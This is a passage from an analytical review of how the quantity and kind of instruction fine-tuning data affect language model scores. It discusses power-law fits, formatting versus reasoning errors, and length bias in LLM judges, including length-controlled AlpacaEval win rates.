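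On an item like this, the perplexity test measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to the approved answer than to a corrupted one. It doesn't show which view the model would express if asked, or whether it would help with a harmful request. A base model may already favor the sensible answer because pretraining text contains a lot of similar advice, in which case extra examples would change little. The reference answer is also one of many reasonable responses, so a model could move toward another equally defensible answer without gaining a point.

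The test also has limited precision. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which could hide a modest improvement. No model trained on more than 1,000 ethics examples, so the effect of 10,000 is unknown. The 2023 version describes ethics as "data-hungry" in one passage, although its results section calls the ability resistant to more data.

Song and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone may not improve ethics and role-play, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback might. That is possible, but they did not test it. Gudibande and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data did reduce toxicity in text the models wrote. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence that demonstrations can't change a model's values.

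Based on the curve, the team cut ethics and role-play to 64 examples each and added examples from other categories to keep the total at 10,000. The AGIEval score of the 7B Chinese LLaMA model rose from 34.6 to 35.4, and its score on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, rose from 36.8 to 36.9. Both benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so these scores would hardly have changed if the cut had made the model's ethical advice worse.

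### Up to two million examples

Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, appear to have found the reverse of Dong and colleagues' result. The 2023 paper's abstract reports that open-ended generation kept improving with more data while math and code stayed quite flat. Ji, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Bloomz-7B1-mt, a multilingual model, on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million Chinese examples from ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 in 12 categories of 142 to 200 prompts each, with different instructions for each category.

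| Category | What the grading instructions reward | Scores as data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Same result as the reference answer | Rose up to 1 million, then stalled |
| Code | Code that would run and meet the requirements | Rose up to 1 million, then stalled |
| Questions without a source text | Closeness to the reference answer | Kept rising |
| Extracting information from a text | Accuracy and use of the text | Kept rising |
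| Writing articles and emails | Fluency and relevance | Rose up to 1 million, then leveled off |
| Brainstorming | Helpfulness, truth and lack of malice | Highest at 200,000 |

The body of the paper qualifies its abstract. Math, code and article writing all improved up to a million examples and then stopped. Math and code differed from article writing mainly in that they were still poor at that point. Most of the categories that kept improving had a reference answer or a source text to check against.

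Much of the remaining conflict with Dong and colleagues arises because the two teams scaled up different kinds of data. Dong and colleagues trained their math models only on math, using questions from the same benchmark as the test. Ji and colleagues added more of a general mixture in which math was one part among many. In Dong and colleagues' own experiments, general data did little for math. Their 7B model scored only 11.1% on GSM8K after training on all 86,060 general conversations, less than it scored after training on 430 math examples. Ji and colleagues' smallest training set was also nearly twice the size of the largest that Dong and colleagues used for any single ability.

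The quality of the answers probably contributed. Dong and colleagues' math set was built by rejection sampling, which keeps only generated solutions that reach the right result. Ji and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's math and code answers contained errors that limited scores as the data grew. They also suggest that a 7B model may be too small for the reasoning these tasks require. They did not vary answer quality or model size, so both explanations remain untested.

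The scoring for open-ended writing made continued gains more likely to appear. ChatGPT generated the training examples and the test prompts, and the same family of models graded the results. The judge may have preferred models with more training because their writing would be closer to ChatGPT's. The grading instructions for articles and emails covered only fluency and topic, so factual errors might not have lowered the score. For brainstorming, Ji and colleagues suggest that the lack of clear standards may have led ChatGPT to give high grades from the start, which would be a ceiling effect.

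### Data amount in newer models

The largest set of fine-tuning experiments gives little support to the idea that more data helps in general. Harada and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples and found no consistent accuracy advantage for the larger ones. They trained more than a thousand models but made this comparison on only three of their 12 base models, and two sample sizes are too few to show the shape of a curve. They had also chosen their training settings in trials with about 1,000 examples, which may have favored the smaller samples.

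The finding of "no consistent advantage" also covers 12 benchmarks, from math and code to AlpacaEval, so it is compatible with gains on some and losses on others. In the team's 1,000-example experiments, math datasets raised math scores in particular, while one of the code datasets helped with a wider range of tasks. Accounting for 90% of the variation in how benchmark scores changed took about five independent dimensions, so a single average would hide much of what fine-tuning did.

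Studies of narrower skills have found that scores keep rising well past 1,000 examples. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained models to use information in a supplied document, using examples generated without human annotation. Each larger training set contained all of the smaller ones, which removes some of the noise from random sampling. The score rose from 13.7 before training to 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with 9,625, with no sign of a plateau.

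*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that returns flattened later for agents that fix software problems. The share of problems solved rose from 6.2% without fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 examples, and the gains began to level off only beyond 48,000. The agents also needed fewer steps per problem, about 94 instead of 115, an improvement that the success rate alone would not show.

*Infinity Instruct* (2025) comes closest to repeating Dong and colleagues' comparison on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scores rose with the amount of data for both basic skills and conversation, most clearly on GSM8K and MATH. The team filled its smaller sets with the answers a reward model rated highest, so each increase in size probably lowered the average rating. Scores rose anyway, which suggests the extra examples added something the best-rated ones lacked.

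## Style settled by 100 examples while accuracy keeps rising

Even a separate curve for each ability combines different kinds of improvement. A math score can rise because a model solves more problems, or because it writes its answers in a form the grading program can read. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tried to separate the two, and found that formatting errors mostly disappeared within 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. In one of their comparisons, an LLM judge overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate of two models.

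The three did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in whether more of it helps.

### Four tasks, up to 15,000 examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, because developers had probably trained the chat versions on similar tasks. They trained each model on one dataset at a time.

| Task | Training data | Examples available | Test |
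|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GSM8K | 7,500 | GSM8K |
| Multihop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 other SubQA questions |
| Code | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Instruction following | Conifer | 5,000 | IFEval |
| Instruction following | Dolly | 15,000 | IFEval |

Answering a multihop question requires using one fact to find another. To answer one SubQA question, about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film, a model must first identify Shirley Temple. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more tests for each. Language models wrote the answers in the code and Conifer sets.

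The team trained models on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset allowed, with three passes over each set. They used smaller batches for smaller sets because they had found that batch size mattered a lot when data was scarce. An 8B model therefore got about 150 updates from 100 examples and about 1,400 from 7,500. This makes it less likely that models trained on the fewest examples scored badly only because training had barely begun, as may have happened in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

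### A power law and its missing ceiling

The team fitted each curve with a power law,

*P* = *a* *D*^(1/*b*)

where *P* is accuracy in percent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on math, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66), or about 48%, close to the 46.5% that the team measured.

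| Examples | Accuracy according to the fit | Gain from doubling the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5% | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 48.0% | 4.5 points |
| 7,500 | 62.4% | 5.9 points |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | 8.3 points |
| 300,000 | 101.0% | – |

The gain per example falls quickly. Each additional hundred examples adds about 1.4 points of accuracy on average between 100 and 1,000 examples, and about 0.2 between 1,000 and 7,500. But each doubling multiplies accuracy by the same factor, about 1.095, so the gain in points per doubling grows.

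The last row is impossible, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. For Llama-3-70B, the fitted math curve passes 100% at about 30,000 examples, only four times the size of the training set. The real curve must fall below the fitted one before then, but a power law has no upper limit and can't show where. It predicts further gains however many examples are added, even if accuracy actually levels off just beyond the last data point. So a good fit up to 7,500 examples is no evidence against a plateau at 20,000.

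A power law can also describe a nearly flat curve. For Llama-3-8B on code, *b* is 23.43, and the fitted score rises from 33% with 100 examples to 40% with 10,000. Each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point, or fewer than two of the 164 problems. A developer deciding whether to pay for another 10,000 examples could reasonably call that a plateau.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had already fine-tuned Llama models on fractions of the GSM8K training set, from 1/32 to all of it. They saw no plateau either. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points, at least from an eighth of the set upward. That range covers only three doublings, too few to reliably distinguish a constant gain per doubling from a power law.

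The two studies differ more in accuracy levels than in the shapes of their curves. Llama-2-7B reached 41.6% after training on the full set in Yuan and colleagues' study, while Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curve for the same model gives about 21%. Both studies used the same problems, so the gap probably comes from the training settings, the form of the solutions or the way the models generated answers. Yuan and colleagues generated answers by always taking the most probable next token. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled at random and penalized repetition of earlier tokens, which may lower accuracy when a solution has to reuse the same numbers.

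The studies also disagree about whether stronger models benefit more from additional data. Yuan and colleagues found that better base models gained less from each doubling of the data. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that larger models gain more, and their fits support this when gains are measured in percentage points. Between 100 and 7,500 math examples, Llama-3-70B's accuracy rises 33 points, from 53% to 86%, while Llama-3-8B's rises 28 points, from 34% to 62%. But the smaller model's accuracy grows more as a ratio.

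### Noise and the choice of instruction data

Scores on IFEval followed the fitted curves less closely than scores on the other tasks. A program checks every IFEval answer, so subjectivity can't explain the irregularity, although Raghavendra and colleagues describe instruction following as more subjective. Random sampling of answers and the weak match between Dolly and the test may have contributed. Dolly's prompts are ordinary requests such as "How do I start running?", while Conifer's contain lists of constraints, as IFEval's do.

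That match mattered more than the number of examples. According to the fits, Llama-3-8B scores about 46% on IFEval after training on either 100 Conifer examples or 5,000 Dolly examples. With 5,000 Conifer examples, it scores about 63%.

The SubQA curve is also imprecise, because the test has only 100 questions. Llama-3-8B scored 36% after training on 1,000 examples, with a standard error of nearly 5 points, whereas the fitted curve gives 28%.

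### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave on GSM8K and SubQA before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and the math answers for arithmetic errors too. A single answer could have several kinds of error.

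The required format for a GSM8K answer was an explanation of the solution, followed by a row of hash marks and the final number. A SubQA answer had to work through the intermediate questions before giving the final answer. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full set.

For Llama-3-8B, the total number of mistakes closely tracked the number of answers with reasoning errors. The r² (the share of variation in one count explained by a linear fit to the other) was 0.98 for math and 0.99 for multihop questions. Between total mistakes and formatting errors, r² was lower, at 0.93 for math and 0.83 for multihop questions.

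These correlations add little evidence because each comes from only four amounts of training data, and any two counts that fall together over four points will be strongly correlated. GPT-4o also examined only wrong answers. Since a wrong answer to a math problem usually contains faulty reasoning, the reasoning count was bound to stay close to the total. The labeling instructions for math also stated that the answer was incorrect, which may have made GPT-4o more likely to find a fault.

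The accuracy curve provides better evidence. If nearly every answer follows the format, then

accuracy ≈ share of correctly formatted answers that are right

and any further gain has to come from the content. On the fitted curve, Llama-3-8B's math accuracy rises by 27 points after the first 100 examples. Formatting can explain only a small part of that, provided GPT-4o's labels are roughly right. Nor does memorization of the test questions seem to explain it, because the models improved in a similar way on GSM1k, a newer set of problems written in the style of GSM8K.

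The model may have improved its content by learning to break problems into steps of a useful size, which one could call a style of working, rather than by gaining a new ability to reason. "Style" in this experiment also means only layout, so the figure of 100 examples applies to two simple answer formats and may not hold for everything people mean by style. For example, when Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT, an authoritative tone appeared early, but the use of lists was still increasing at the largest amount of training data.

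### The judge's reversal on GSM8K

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples from either GSM8K or SubQA. GPT-4o then compared the LIMA-trained model's answers with those of the model trained for each task.

| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA training | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task training | 46.5% | 36% |
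| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the model trained on math problems was three times as accurate as the LIMA-trained model, yet GPT-4o preferred it on only two or three questions in a thousand. On at least 32% of the questions, only the math-trained model was right. If GPT-4o saw the same answers that the program scored, it preferred an incorrect answer from the LIMA-trained model on at least 70% of all the questions. These include at least 16% of all the questions where it chose a wrong answer over a right one, even if every "neither" verdict fell on a question that only the math-trained model got right.

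The judge's instructions help to explain this. GPT-4o received the same question as the crowd workers in LIMA's human study. Both were told to imagine having a super-intelligent assistant and needing help, then to choose the answer that best satisfies that need or say that neither is significantly better. The instructions include no solution and no request to check the result.

The math-trained model had learned to write in GSM8K's terse notation. One training answer has the question of how many clips Natalia sold in May, then two asterisks and a one-line calculation. The same pattern follows for the total, and the answer ends with hash marks and 72. A model trained on LIMA's examples learns to explain things in readable prose, which someone who wanted help and didn't check the arithmetic might well prefer.

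The accuracy figures may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the LIMA-trained model had never learned to put its result after a row of hash marks. If the scoring program looked for the number only there, it would have marked some correct answers wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues don't state how the program found the final number. Rescoring the LIMA-trained model with a program that accepts a number anywhere in the conclusion would show how much of the 32-point difference remains.

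### When judges are asked about correctness

Other judges did much better on GSM8K when their instructions asked about correctness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed LLM judges two worked solutions and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. When exactly one solution was right, the best judge identified it 78% of the time. The larger judges also consistently chose more answers from the model that was more accurate overall.

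Yet form still mattered, since a simple classifier that saw only the words or the grammatical patterns in the two solutions could predict about 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts. Judges did best when the right solution came from the stronger model. When the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models tend to write more convincingly. In their study, convincing writing usually came with higher accuracy, so the judges still ranked the models correctly. By contrast, training on GSM8K's notation made a model more accurate but its answers less pleasant to read.

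The two studies use different judges and models as well as different instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking about correctness. Isolating it would require GPT-4o to judge the same pairs of answers under both sets of instructions.

On SubQA, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model even though its instructions didn't mention correctness. SubQA's training answers are easier to read, which left the task-trained model with less of a disadvantage in style. They restate the question, announce a step-by-step answer, give each intermediate fact and end with a sentence stating the final answer. A wrong name may also be easier to notice than a mistake in the middle of a calculation, and the LIMA-trained model may have discussed the question without answering it. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. One test would have been to rewrite the math-trained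 model's answers as ordinary prose, with the same numbers, before showing them to the judge.

Every model in this comparison was trained on 1,000 examples, so the reversal reflects the kind of data rather than the amount. But it suggests how a judge could produce a false plateau. Models trained on 100, 1,000 and 7,500 GSM8K examples would all have used much the same notation, so if GPT-4o had compared each with the LIMA-trained model, their win rates would probably have stayed near zero while their accuracy rose.

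### Answering questions about new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether practice with multihop questions helps a model use facts it couldn't have learned in pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asks for the new fact, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other requires a further step, such as naming that artist's father.

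With the relevant event included in the prompt, the models scored as follows.

| Earlier fine-tuning | Direct questions | Multihop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 34% |
| LIMA | 58% | 48% |
| Multihop questions based on SubQA | 86% | 71% |

Of the 37 points between the first and last rows on multihop questions, 14 came from learning to answer questions in general, as LIMA teaches, and the other 23 came from practice at this particular kind of question. The practice data, which was based on SubQA, contained none of the new events, so it must have improved how the model used the information in the prompt. But it was larger than LIMA's thousand examples and closely matched the test, so the experiment doesn't separate a general gain in reasoning from familiarity with the task.

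### Measuring the dose in bits

Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept nearly all of these results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the program needed to reach a chosen score rather than the number of examples, so to them a rising curve means only that higher scores require longer programs.

When a program consists of training examples, its length depends on how predictable they are. The model compresses each batch before training on it, at a cost of about

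−log₂ *p*

bits for a token to which it assigns probability *p*. A token with a probability of one-half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. The finished program reverses the process, decompressing a batch, updating the model on it and moving on to the next. Two examples of the same length can therefore be very different doses, although each counts as one in Raghavendra and colleagues' curves.

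The two teams largely agree on the shape of the curves. The base model Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and was still far below that score at 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes). Its best IFEval score took about 25 million bits. The developers' fully post-trained versions of the models gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. However, their post-training had included GSM8K and IFEval training data, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the difference.

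Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge. They count knowledge as superficial if a model can use it after changes to its output layer alone, and such changes weren't enough for GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that they see no reason to limit superficial changes to one layer, and they found that other methods reached higher scores with shorter programs.

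Their definition makes the hypothesis more precise but hard to refute. They give no cutoff for how short a program must be or how high it must score, because they see no principled way to choose one. Readers could therefore accept every number in both papers and still disagree about whether fine-tuning is superficial. The hypothesis also requires a task to be difficult without the model, and they can't measure how long a program would have to be in that case.

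Lambert takes a position between the two in his Interconnects essay. He rejects the hypothesis as stated but thinks training after pretraining mostly draws out behavior the base model already has. Adding examples from one math dataset kept improving results up to 14.3 million examples, though most of the improvement came early. He accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills but thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

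Some of the best evidence that a small change can be enough comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to raise the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

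Before this training, the model scored 88.2% in another evaluation that Morris and colleagues report, so much of the gain from 76% may have come from adapting to the first evaluation's format. Format is less likely to explain all of the gains on harder tests. Training just 13 parameters raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6% on a set of competition problems. But the model had already been instruction-tuned and may have seen similar problems, and Llama models responded less to such small changes.

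The length of the finished program can mislead a developer deciding how much data to buy, because it doesn't include the data needed to find that program. Morris and colleagues found their 26 bytes by training on all 7,500 GSM8K problems for three passes, with four attempts at each problem per pass. In total, they checked about 90,000 attempted solutions against known answers.

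## The 1,000 longest answers and the effect of length on judged scores

GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers on GSM8K, though most were wrong. That model had learned from long, readable text, while the other model had learned from terse calculations. Length is the easiest of these differences to measure, and it can also be used to choose training data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 answers generated by an OpenAI model. LLM judges preferred this model to one trained on LIMA's carefully chosen examples.

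The long answers may have taught the model more, or the judges may have favored long answers regardless of content. If the judges favored length, a small training set can look sufficient when it has mainly taught a model to write longer answers.

### Filtering Alpaca for accuracy

An earlier paper, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), shrank Alpaca using quality scores. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of all 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models on the filtered set and on the full one with the same script. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on the filtered set on all four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts, and the majority chose AlpaGasus on 63, Alpaca on 33 and neither on 64. The researchers also filtered Dolly's 15,000 human-written examples, and GPT-4 preferred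 a model trained on the 2,996 they kept to one trained on all of them.

A model trained on less than a fifth of Alpaca therefore beat one trained on all of it, but more data still helped within the filtered set. Models trained on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 filtered examples did worse than the model trained on all 9,229, and matching the model trained on the full Alpaca took about 6,000. These results show no plateau in the accurate data. Adding the rejected examples lowered the judged quality.

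The order was different on MMLU, where the 7B model scored 36.9 after training on 9,000 random examples, 38.8 after the filtered set and 40.9 after all 52,000. The two-point gap between the filtered and full sets is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The filtered set led on three other benchmarks, by less than a point each. Someone relying only on MMLU would have kept the more than 80% of the data that GPT-4's verdicts alone would have led them to discard.

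### The thousand longest answers

Zhao and colleagues selected training examples by length alone, without a quality score. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers and compared it with versions trained on all of Alpaca, on LIMA, and on the 1,000 examples that AlpaGasus's method rated highest. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to 1,030 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model on 46.3% of prompts, lost on 28.3%, and tied on the rest. It also beat the other two models, and all three results held when Google's PaLM-2 was the judge. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, it beat a model trained on the full AlpaGasus set of about 9,000 examples.

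Most of the long answers had received an accuracy score of only 3.5, and few were among the thousand that AlpaGasus's method rated highest.

The team also trained models on the 1,000 shortest answers and on a random 1,000. PaLM-2 preferred the longest set to the random one on 72.1% of prompts and to the shortest on 97.0%. On MT-Bench, the shortest set scored 1.78, the random set 3.74 and the longest set 3.96, though the difference between the last two is within the benchmark's noise. All 52,000 examples together also scored 3.74. On this test, which 1,000 examples were used mattered far more than using 52 times as many, although most of the range comes from how badly the shortest answers did.

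AlpacaEval results can be compared across three base models. Each cell gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, followed by the average answer length in characters.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.7%, 586 | 3.4%, 450 | 3.9%, 556 |
| 1,000 rated highest for accuracy | 2.7%, 745 | 4.9%, 502 | 4.9%, 540 |
| LIMA | 2.7%, 1,360 | 6.8%, 1,197 | 5.6%, 1,097 |
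| 1,000 longest | 3.2%, 1,810 | 7.1%, 937 | 4.8%, 1,104 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.0%, 1,732 | 11.7%, 1,170 | 8.4%, 1,646 |

For the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo criticized each long answer and wrote a better version. The gaps between LIMA and the original 1,000 longest answers are all below one point, which is within the noise for 805 prompts. In the direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred LIMA on Llama-2-13B, so the advantage of the longest answers depends on the base model.

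### Checks on the role of length

Zhao and colleagues concluded from several kinds of evidence that the judges' length bias does not explain their results. Rewriting the training answers nearly doubled the 7B model's win rate while making its output slightly shorter, so something other than length matters. The 7B model trained on the longest answers also wrote answers of similar length to the LIMA-trained model's on the 1,030 prompts, though it wrote a third more on AlpacaEval. The Mistral models provide better evidence, since the one trained on the longest answers wrote less than the LIMA-trained one and scored about as well.

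The team then tried to equalize lengths directly. In one test, they prevented the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the 1,000 longest answers. But a model forced to write more than it otherwise would may well produce filler, which makes it easy to beat.

A fairer test used prompts to adjust answer length. The team asked the Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca for a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on the 1,000 longest answers. They also asked the 1,000-longest model to use as few words as possible, which brought its answers to 158 tokens, compared with 143 for AlpaGasus. Both judges preferred the 1,000-longest model in each case.

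Another check doubled the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. This raised one model's average answer from 1,801 to 2,478 characters and changed its win rate from 7.88% to 7.83%. The average could rise this way only if some answers had been reaching the old limit, which is several times the average length. The check therefore made some extremely long answers even longer, which provides little evidence about the difference between a short answer and a full one.

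People who were told to judge relevance and helpfulness and ignore length compared the 7B model trained on the 1,000 longest answers with the one trained on all of Alpaca. The model trained on the longest answers won 71.0% of 425 votes on 100 prompts. Together with the prompt test, this makes it unlikely that length bias accounts for its whole lead over Alpaca. There is less evidence about LIMA, because neither the human study nor the tests with equalized lengths included it.

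### Benchmark scores

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 7B models on four academic benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They excluded GSM8K because every model did badly on it, and HellaSwag because some of its wikiHow articles also appear in LIMA. The base model averaged 53.1. The average rose to 53.3 after training on all of Alpaca, to about 54 with the thousand longest answers, to 55.9 with LIMA and to 56.4 with the rewritten answers. The model trained on LIMA scored almost two points higher than the one trained on the original thousand longest answers, although the judges had ranked it lower.

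Nearly four-fifths of the rewritten set's gain came from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 39.0 to 49.6, while MMLU went from 46.6 to 46.8. Vicuna's smallest training set had produced a similar jump on TruthfulQA. The paper takes the improvement as evidence that fine-tuning can make a model more factual, but the models apparently became better at rejecting common misconceptions, with little sign of added knowledge.

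### How a small set gains from length

Length can affect a comparison of dataset sizes because selecting a small set for quality often means selecting long answers, sometimes explicitly. LIMA's filter removed Stack Exchange answers of fewer than 1,200 characters. AlpaGasus's accuracy scores favored long answers much less. Models trained on its thousand top-scoring answers wrote only slightly more than the Alpaca models on two of the three base models, and slightly less on the third.

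Models fine-tuned on longer answers tend to write longer answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on only Alpaca's thousand longest answers, instead of the full dataset, tripled the average length of its AlpacaEval outputs, from 586 to 1,810 characters. But training length only loosely predicts output length, because LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as those thousand and led to outputs of similar length.

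A judge that rewards length gives longer outputs higher scores. If the large set consists mostly of short answers, a model trained on only the 1,000 longest answers matches or beats one trained on the large set, and a plot of scores against the number of examples appears to flatten or even fall. But the two points on the plot differ in the kind of data as well as the amount.

Long answers may also be better training material. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted two instruction datasets by four simple measures and split each into thirds with equal numbers of tokens. The ratio of answer length to prompt length most reliably predicted which third would give the lowest perplexity on held-out data, a score that involves no judge. LLM judges' scores for the thirds overlapped heavily. The team trained each model only once. Examples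 with a high ratio also contain more answer text for the same number of tokens, and answer text provides most of the training signal.

### Judges that mark down padding

Length bias varies between judges and has changed over time. GPT-3.5, which graded the answers behind LIMA's dose curve, was particularly prone to favoring padded answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on 500 math and science questions by padding one of two answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it, often by enough to reverse their original preference.

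Using a single set of judging instructions, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no linear relation between length and verdict in 21 judges on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011. These correlations are surprisingly low, because a longer answer often contains more, so even a fair judge should favor it somewhat. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but rewarded completeness.

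People also favor longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that converse by speech, human raters favored them by 12.9% and LLM judges by 17.3%, so replacing the judge with people would reduce the problem but not remove it. A team that rescored an old dose comparison with a 2026 judge might also get a different curve from the same answers, particularly if one dose had taught the model to pad its answers.

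### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues developed a statistical correction for AlpacaEval. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, then use it to predict the win rate if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference model's. For prompt *x*, the probability that model *m* beats reference *b* is

P(*m* wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ / *s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

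where the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term is the general difference in strength between the models. In the length term, Δ is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the reference answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each additional paragraph counts for less, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the reference model.

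The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all 805 prompts with Δ set to zero, which removes the length term. A model compared with itself still gets 50%.

The team tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate, both in percent.

| Model | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
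|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range across the three prompts shrank from 41 points to 10. Claude 2.1's shrank only from 15 to 12, so the request for detail may have improved its answers in ways that the length term didn't capture.

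The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference of that size could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). Some models' win rates changed considerably. Before the correction, a fine-tuned Mistral model using the best of 16 attempts had a win rate of 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while a version of GPT-4 had 15.8% with answers averaging 1,140 characters. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%.

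The same thing can happen in a dose comparison. In a hypothetical case, one model is trained on 1,000 long answers and another on 50,000 short ones, and both are compared with the same reference model. For simplicity, each model's answers differ from the reference answers by a constant length, φ is 1, and all prompts are equally hard.

| | 1,000 long examples | 50,000 short examples |
|---|---|---|
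| Strength relative to reference, in log-odds | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Length difference, in standard deviations | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Length term | +0.76 | −0.46 |
| Total log-odds | +0.36 | −0.96 |
| Raw win rate | 59% | 28% |
| Win rate at equal length | 40% | 38% |

The correction cuts the small set's lead from 31 points to 2, so the two sets look about equally good. Without it, someone might have concluded that the extra data was harmful.

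### When better data makes answers longer

A longer answer can be better because it covers an exception, shows the steps of a calculation or includes an example that clarifies an explanation. If more training data teaches a model to add such material, correcting scores for length removes some of the real improvement.

Suppose a larger dose raises the log-odds of winning by 1.0. More accurate answers account for 0.4, useful extra content for 0.3, and the judge's preference for length for the remaining 0.3. The true improvement is then 0.7, which the raw score overstates at 1.0 and the score at equal length understates at about 0.4. If correcting for length flattens a dose-response curve, the original rise may still have been partly genuine.

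Length is a causal mediator, because the training data affects length and length affects the score. Dubois and colleagues deliberately treat its effect as unwanted. Their method estimates how good a model's answers are for their length, which is useful for a leaderboard that developers may try to game. A dose-response study, however, is usually meant to measure how much the data improved the answers, including any improvement that needed more words.

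Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, give evidence that the correction can go too far. They compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows how often the specially prompted answers beat the ordinary ones.

| Request | Human raters | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled |
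|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

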